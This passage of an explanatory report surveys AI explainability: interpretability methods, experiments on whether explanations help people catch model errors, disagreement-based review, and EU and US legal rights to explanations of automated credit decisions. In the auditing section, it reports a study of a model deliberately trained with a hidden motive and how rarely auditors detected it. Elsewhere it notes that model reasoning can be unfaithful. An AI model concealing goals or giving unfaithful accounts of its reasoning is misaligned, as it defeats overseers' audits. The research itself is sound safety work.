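A graph can also predict the right output while misrepresenting the steps that produced it. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small artificial network whose workings were already known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, presumably because leaving out a middle step means fewer active features to penalize. If a model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, such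 a graph might show Dallas leading straight to Austin. The researchers found only preliminary signs of the problem in real language models. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues had reason to believe the model used the middle step, because replacing the Texas features with California ones changed Haiku's answer to Sacramento.

### What the laboratories are doing now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team writes that even a nearly complete account still seems "far out of reach". It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expecting classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers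 already know what they want to study, it recommends collecting examples and trying simpler methods first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by results on concrete tasks.

OpenAI's work on models with nearly all weights set to zero, described earlier, instead makes the network itself easier to trace. Anthropic is still developing ways to read ordinary models, and in May 2026 it published a method that produces text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. A description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. On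 a scale where 0 means guessing the average every time and 1 means a perfect match, the descriptions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped to solve a problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

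Descriptions of this kind combine the two approaches, but like written reasoning, they can be false. Some mention phrases that do not appear in the input. A reader can catch those mistakes by checking the input, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long text. Anthropic has nevertheless used it in safety audits of two models before their release.

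### Would either kind of account help a doctor, a loan officer or an auditor?

A doctor can use a model's written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the model cites a raised liver enzyme, the doctor can look at the blood test. This catches false statements, but it does not reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. To look for one, the doctor could use a version of the hint test, deleting a colleague's suggested diagnosis from the request and asking again. A different answer would suggest that the model had relied on the colleague's diagnosis. Answers can also vary by chance, so it would be worth asking several times.

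A loan officer could do the same by changing an applicant's address. If the decision changes but the written reasons mention only debt, the reasons are incomplete. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it covers only the facts the officer thinks to change. Circuit tracing is of little use to either of them today, because it needs access to the network's internals, a specially trained transcoder and hours of expert time for a short text. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their medical example is no reason to trust a model's answers without a human expert.

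An auditor examining a model before its release has more time and may have full access. Anthropic tested its new method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor that could read the internal descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that instilled it. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

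At that rate, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit detects such a fault 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 8.6%. A positive finding is much more useful because it gives the auditor something specific to confirm, as the stray Russian answers did when they led back to the training data.

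## Does an explanation help people catch a model's mistakes?

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 20 of the errors, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions. That adds 19 new errors, so 49 remain. Reviewing all 1,000 cases reduced the total by only one error, but the review would seem to have worked well if we counted only the 20 corrections.

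In general, let *E* be the number of errors a model makes in *N* cases. If a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *o* of the correct decisions, the number of errors left is

(1 − *c*)*E* + *o*(*N* − *E*).

In the example, review reduces errors only if *c* is more than 19 times *o*. A more accurate model is harder to improve on. If the model made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would correct 4 and add about 20, leaving about 26 errors.

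The 2017 argument for explanations is based on the assumption that an overseer who cannot see a model's reasons cannot catch its errors. If so, showing people the reasons should help them correct more errors without overturning more correct decisions. But an explanation might make people more likely to accept whatever the model decides. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, and an explanation cuts the reviewer's corrections from 20 to 15 and wrong reversals from 19 to 9. The total number of remaining errors falls from 49 to 44, even though the reviewer catches fewer of the model's mistakes. An experiment has to measure the rates of both corrections and wrong reversals to tell whether an explanation improves oversight.

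### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 breast X-rays on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

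| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from bad suggestions, because good suggestions may also have raised accuracy in the first column. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

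Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. When a program wrongly marked a bulge, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

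A false alarm at least gives the reader something to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of cases where the AI missed a cancer. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the relevant cases. A heatmap would be unlikely to help here, since there is no reason for it to highlight a cancer the program has overlooked.

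People can also reject good advice because it comes from a program. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, may be an example. Physicians who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have dismissed its good suggestions or failed to ask it the right questions, and the scores do not show which.

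### Explanations make people agree

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow its advice would have improved their results. In one experiment, people's estimates of house prices were off by an average of $331,000 without the AI and $232,000 when they saw its estimates and explanations. The AI's own estimates were off by only $200,000.

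Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME, the method that approximates a model near one input, usually highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument based on an exam preparation book.

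On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the beer reviews (88%) or on the other tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

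The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To correct a mistake, a person has to suspect it and know the right answer.

Newer experiments with explanations in ordinary language have mostly found the same pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but did not help them override wrong advice, which they did only about 40% of the time either way. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have done better than the average participant in either group.

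The car-price AI combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the final advice. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the two assessments agreed or not. Even so, people followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, and did not become more critical when they saw them disagree.

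*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested language models' written reasoning, summaries of that reasoning, and explanations produced afterwards on people who could not check the answers. Explanations produced afterwards and the reasoning itself both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Only "dual" explanations, which gave people two accounts to weigh, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is more encouraging than Bansal and colleagues' result with evidence for two answers, but the two studies used different tasks and explanations.

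People may miss errors partly because they stop reading critically once they agree with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws. Those who agreed with the model's answer were less likely to notice the flaw. People who missed it trusted the model almost as much as when the reasoning was sound, while those who spotted it trusted the model much less. This is a problem for reviewers who are supposed to catch plausible mistakes, because they are most likely to agree with plausible answers.

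### Heatmaps that revealed the fault

These results might only mean that the explanations didn't show what was wrong. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations that made the fault visible. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether each patient with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

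Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with it. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. One of the biased models gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as the low-density bones typical of old age.

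Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist gives the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the researchers concluded that it did little to reduce the harm. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice the misplaced highlighting and disregard the prediction. The heatmaps reflected the model faithfully enough to contain this clue, but the clinicians did not use it, perhaps because they did not understand what a bright patch over a bone meant. The losses might be smaller on a ward than in this online survey, because doctors there can examine the patient and order more tests.

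Heatmaps from an unbiased program have also added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase could have been due to chance.

### What hundreds of experiments show together

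Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare results measured in different ways, they expressed each difference in average performance as a fraction of the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

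The result depended much more on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46. When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

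Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can recognise a bird can tell when the AI has misidentified it, even without knowing how the AI reached its answer. This complicates human oversight of very accurate models, because reviewers may be least able to judge a model's answers when it is better at the task than they are.

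The same researchers now update the analysis automatically, using AI agents to find and read new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on AI that generates text or images. The overall pattern is almost unchanged. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

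The update does find that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, which may mean that explanations have improved along with the models. The finding does not show that people caught more mistakes, because people would also do better than they do alone if they simply followed a strong AI more often. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments. Dividing a task between the person and the AI was linked to larger gains over people alone and to better results relative to the stronger of the two.

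### When explanations did help

A study in which the AI never makes a mistake cannot show whether explanations help people notice errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped clinicians, but all the advice they received was correct.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used a model that did make mistakes. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help, and 7.2 points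 more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Their figures show a benefit over seeing a list of five diagnoses, but not over seeing a single diagnosis without reasoning. The radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. With the list, they followed GPT-4's wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

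The advantage of reasoning over a diagnosis alone must therefore have come mostly from something other than catching mistakes. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked for just a diagnosis, and the radiologists were also somewhat more likely to follow correct advice that came with reasoning. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but disappeared in the cases where the versions of the advice were all right or all wrong. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups. These results are good evidence that the form of an explanation matters, and weaker evidence that reasoning helps experts catch mistakes.

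Explanations seem safest when they direct people to something they can check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an AI assessed factual claims and explained how specific parts of the evidence supported its verdict or its level of certainty. People who saw these explanations were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw none, whereas earlier studies of fact-checking had found that general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, also found no clear reduction in reliance on wrong advice, although people rated the explanations as helpful. Users' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor test of whether it improves their decisions.

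The time it takes to check a decision helps to explain these results. Suppose 5% of a bank's automated loan decisions are wrong and each uncaught error causes two hours of extra work. A perfect check would save an average of six minutes per case, so if reading the file takes ten minutes, a loan officer has good reason to skip it. If the explanation identifies the line in a bank statement that the model used for the applicant's income, the officer can compare the two in a minute and might do so every time. That comparison would catch a misread income, but not a fact that the model should have considered and the explanation omits.

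*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research that found more automation bias when an output was harder to verify. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that people's reliance on an AI depends more on whether they can check a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation. Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews fit this pattern. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and explanations made them more accurate on the cases it got wrong.

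Another approach is to discourage people from accepting advice without thinking, for example by requiring them to answer before they see the model's answer. Mishra and colleagues report that such methods reduce reliance on wrong advice but take more effort. They may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a view, but hardly helped afterwards.

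### Calling a person when two black boxes disagree

A reviewer who checks every decision spends most of the time on correct ones. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to choose which decisions need attention without looking inside the model. A second model, trained separately, does the same task, and a person decides only the cases where the two disagree.

The researchers tested the idea on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with two networks, a ResNet and an older design called VGG. The networks' top predictions differed on 11,645 photographs, or 23.3%. They assumed that a person would always label these correctly, and did not ask anyone to label them.

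| Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| VGG alone | 10.1% |
| ResNet alone | 8.0% |
| Both networks' predictions combined | 7.8% |
| ResNet, with a random 23.3% of photographs sent to a person | 6.2% |
| ResNet, with disagreements sent to a person | 2.8% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because the person does the same amount of work in both. Disagreement between the two networks picked out 64.6% of ResNet's errors, nearly three times as many as random selection would be expected to find, without any explanation of either network.

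The 2.8% error rate unrealistically assumes that the person makes no mistakes. The ImageNet organisers' two annotators had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. If people made errors at those rates on the 23.3% of photographs sent to them, the overall error would be about 4.0% or 5.6%. It could be higher, since photographs on which two networks disagree are probably harder than average. Seeing the networks' answers first might also influence the person.

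The scheme misses every error on which the two models agree. Two models trained on the same hospital records could both wrongly learn that asthma protects people with pneumonia, and a doctor would get no warning because the models would not disagree. The second model would be more likely to expose the error if it were trained on different data or used different kinds of information.

Fridman and colleagues also applied the idea to driving. They trained a network on 420 hours of video from Tesla cars and compared its steering with Autopilot's. Disagreement between the two predicted 90.4% of the occasions when Autopilot stopped steering in situations that human annotators had judged difficult. But a warning is useful only if the driver has time to react.

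### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Organisations often say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve its outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, doubted that checking individual outputs was adequate. They thought it more important to make someone accountable for the whole process.

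The experiments give them good reason for doubt, but holding someone accountable does not catch errors either. Whoever is responsible for the process still needs to know how many mistakes the reviewers correct and how many they introduce. A bank could find out by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' work, much as researchers do in experiments. If the reviewers did no better than the one in the opening example, the bank could have them focus on a smaller number of doubtful cases.

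The Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation report lists six kinds of oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. They include human approval of every decision, arrangements in which people handle only exceptions, and "kill switches" that stop a system immediately. A law that requires human oversight without specifying which kind could therefore lead to very different levels of protection. The list also includes ways for people to contest a decision. An applicant can point out that the bank has recorded the wrong income, an error that a reviewer looking only at the file might never find.

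## What must a person be told when an algorithm decides against them?

An applicant can correct a wrong income figure only after learning that income counted against them. Whether a lender has to tell them depends on where they live. In Europe, the right to an explanation has mostly depended on how much of the decision a machine made, while American credit law requires an explanation whenever a lender refuses, regardless of how the decision was made.

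### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them just as significantly. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

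Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but neither article contains the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights on their own. Samek and colleagues were therefore taking a side in 2017 when they wrote of a "right to explanation". According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Goodman and Flaxman thought the GDPR contained such a right, while Wachter, who later helped propose counterfactual explanations, and others thought it did not.

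On the narrow reading, a bank could send every customer the same general description of its scoring system, while the broad reading would require it to explain each refusal. Some national courts leaned towards the narrow reading. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights it gave to each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

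### When a credit score is itself a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court.

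Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company had to explain anything, because the agency had made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, closed this gap in December 2023. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

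The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never objects. An agency whose scores play this decisive role must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions and give people the information described in Article 15. The judges did not settle how much of its calculation SCHUFA could keep secret.

The judges also did not put a number on "draws strongly". Presumably, a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores meets the test and one whose staff approve half of them does not. National courts will have to decide the cases in between. But a bank employee's signature does not by itself take the score outside Article 22, which is an important limit on companies because people readily accept a machine's advice.

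### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her unable to afford the payments. The country's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company replied that trade secrecy protected it from saying more than it already had. It had told CK that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", and had given her a score that suggested very good credit, contradicting the actual assessment.

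A court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. The new court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and the expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
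- the value that the formula gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to get a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that all this was true.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation", which ended the old dispute for decisions covered by Article 22. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK.

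The judges added that the complexity of a calculation does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. A lender that uses a deep network therefore cannot defend an unexplained refusal by saying that nobody understands the model. But the ruling does not ban such models, and it requires much less than a full account of their calculations.

Trade secrets can still limit what a person sees. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it can no longer decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to pass on, so the applicant may never see all of it. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

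### One refusal written in three ways

Suppose a lender estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will fail to repay, and its system automatically refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant has used 70% of her credit limit, missed one payment in the past year and spent two years in her job. As a formula, her refusal is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4 + 0.03*d* + 0.8*m* − 0.2*y* = −4 + 2.1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −1.5,

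where *d* is the percentage of the limit used, *m* is the number of missed payments and *y* is the number of years in the job. This makes *p* about 18%.

A list of attributions could compare her with the average applicant, who has used 40% of the limit, missed 0.2 payments and spent five years in the job. Her total is 2.14 higher than the average applicant's. Her debt accounts for 42% of the difference, the missed payment for 30% and her shorter time in the job for 28%.

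A counterfactual would be a single sentence: "If you had missed no payments, we would have estimated your risk at 9% and approved the loan."

The formula alone would probably fail the CJEU's test, because most applicants would not know how to interpret 0.8 or a logarithm. It would be more useful to an authority or court verifying the lender's explanation.

The attributions come closer, because they show which data the lender used and roughly how much each fact mattered. But they could mislead her about what to do. The missed payment accounts for less than a third of the difference, yet she would have got the loan without it. The percentages are exact because the formula is simple, whereas a deep network would need a separate method to estimate them. If those estimates misrepresented how the network reached its decision, the lender would not have described the principles "actually applied".

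The counterfactual has the most support in the judgment. The CJEU wrote that a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. But this counterfactual doesn't disclose that the lender also used her debt and her time in the job, which the judges require. A better notice would name all three facts and add that reducing her debt from 70% to 46% of the limit would also have reversed the decision. The lender can confirm both changes by rerunning the model, which works just as well for a deep network.

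Even that notice would not show that the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrated this limit of counterfactuals with their German borrowers. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view and contest the decision. A counterfactual shows an applicant how to get a different answer next time, but it may give her few grounds for contesting the current refusal.

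### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer considers the score alongside the rest of the file and makes an independent decision. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers many of these cases, because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. According to Górski, consumers are entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

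Member states had to apply their national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret them. Górski points out that terms such as "logic" and "significance" remain vague, and expects the GDPR's similar wording to guide their interpretation. If so, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling could protect far more borrowers than Article 22 does.

Article 86 of the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that is taking effect in stages, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and access to public benefits as well as credit. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to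 a similar degree, but the right applies even if a human made the decision.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Górski therefore concludes that it is irrelevant to credit scoring, which seems right for loans under the Consumer Credit Directive. But the directive does not cover mortgages, so Article 86 may still help someone whose mortgage application an employee refused based on a model's output.

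Patients have weaker rights under these laws. The AI Act regulates most diagnostic software as medical devices, which are not on the list that Article 86 refers to. Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not apply either, because a doctor makes the diagnosis. So when a doctor relies on a network's reading of a scan, the patient usually has no right under either article to an explanation of that reading.

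### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. A lender can't satisfy this rule by writing only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network made the decision.

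The reasons a lender gives can be very short. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The woman in the example might learn only that her balances were too high compared with her credit limits, and not that 46% would have been low enough.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender using a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or with those who only just passed. As with attributions, the choice of baseline affects the result. Compared with all applicants, the woman's debt adds 0.9 to her total, the missed payment 0.64 and her time in the job 0.6, so debt comes first. If those who only just passed had, on average, used 60% of their limit, missed 0.2 payments and spent two years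 in their jobs, the missed payment would still add 0.64, but debt would add only 0.3 and time in the job nothing. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore give her different main reasons while both following the commentary.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to modern models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers algorithms so complex that a lender cannot accurately identify its reasons for a refusal. The bureau said the law makes no exception for these algorithms, so a lender may not use one if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if the real reason was different or more specific.

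The bureau withdrew both circulars with effect from 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). The bureau wrote that it would issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, and it argued that nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

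The Federal Register notice identified no legal error in either circular and did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give specific reasons, and a court could still decide that complexity does not excuse a failure to do so. The NCLC explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. Applicants may lose more from reduced enforcement, because the bureau announced that it would bring only the cases the law requires.

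| Source of the right | What triggers it | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A fully automated decision with serious effects, including a score on which a lender relies strongly | How the company actually used their data to reach the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision |
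| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system that the person believes has harmed their health, safety or rights, if no other EU law provides the explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | The principal reasons |

The American right is the easiest to trigger, since an applicant does not need to know whether the lender used an algorithm, but it provides the least detail. The GDPR entitles people to a fuller account, but a rejected applicant may not know whether a machine made the decision or how much a bank relied on a score.

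### Should the law require an explanation or a justification?

Górski argues that technical explanations often give consumers the wrong kind of information. Developers created explanation methods mainly to find faults in their own models. In earlier research he cites, lawyers who saw passages highlighted by these methods were unsure what to make of them, because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments. He thinks a lender can formally comply with a right to explanation by sending such material and still leave the applicant unable to use it.

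Górski distinguishes between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to the result, but need not describe the neural activity or passing mood behind it. A judge who relies on an expert's opinion also can't simply report that the expert decided the matter. By analogy, a bank that uses a credit agency should give its own reasons instead of citing the score. Górski wants these reasons to combine the facts of the case with the relevant legal and contractual rules in a logical argument that the applicant can dispute.

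A duty to justify a decision would sometimes expose problems that an accurate explanation leaves unresolved. In one of his examples, a lender tells a 55-year-old that it would have approved the loan if they had been 50 or younger. The explanation may be accurate, but the applicant cannot act on it. If the lender had to justify the refusal, it would have to defend its use of age.

But a good justification may be unrelated to the real reason. Suppose a network refuses our applicant mainly because of her postcode, and would have refused her even if she had very little debt. The lender could write that using 70% of a credit limit is a recognised sign of financial strain. That would be true and a reasonable argument for refusal, but paying off the debt would not get her a loan. She also couldn't challenge the use of her address, because the lender hadn't mentioned it, although German law at the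 time of the SCHUFA case did not allow scores based exclusively on address data.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats accuracy as part of what the law requires. It covers data protection, the duties of company directors and others who manage someone else's interests, and product safety and liability. Each area needed explanations with different properties, and existing methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The main weaknesses were in how correct the explanations were and how confident anyone could be in them. On this view, a poor technical explanation needs to be made more faithful, which turning it into a legal argument would not do.

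The wording of *Dun & Bradstreet*, which Górski's paper does not discuss, also counts against relying on justification alone. The CJEU required an account of the principles "actually applied", and a plausible argument composed afterwards would not meet that requirement if the model had relied on something else. The judges do agree with Górski that formulas and lists of steps are of little use to an ordinary person. He wants lenders to provide both technical explanations and justifications, with a person responsible for turning the technical findings into reasons.

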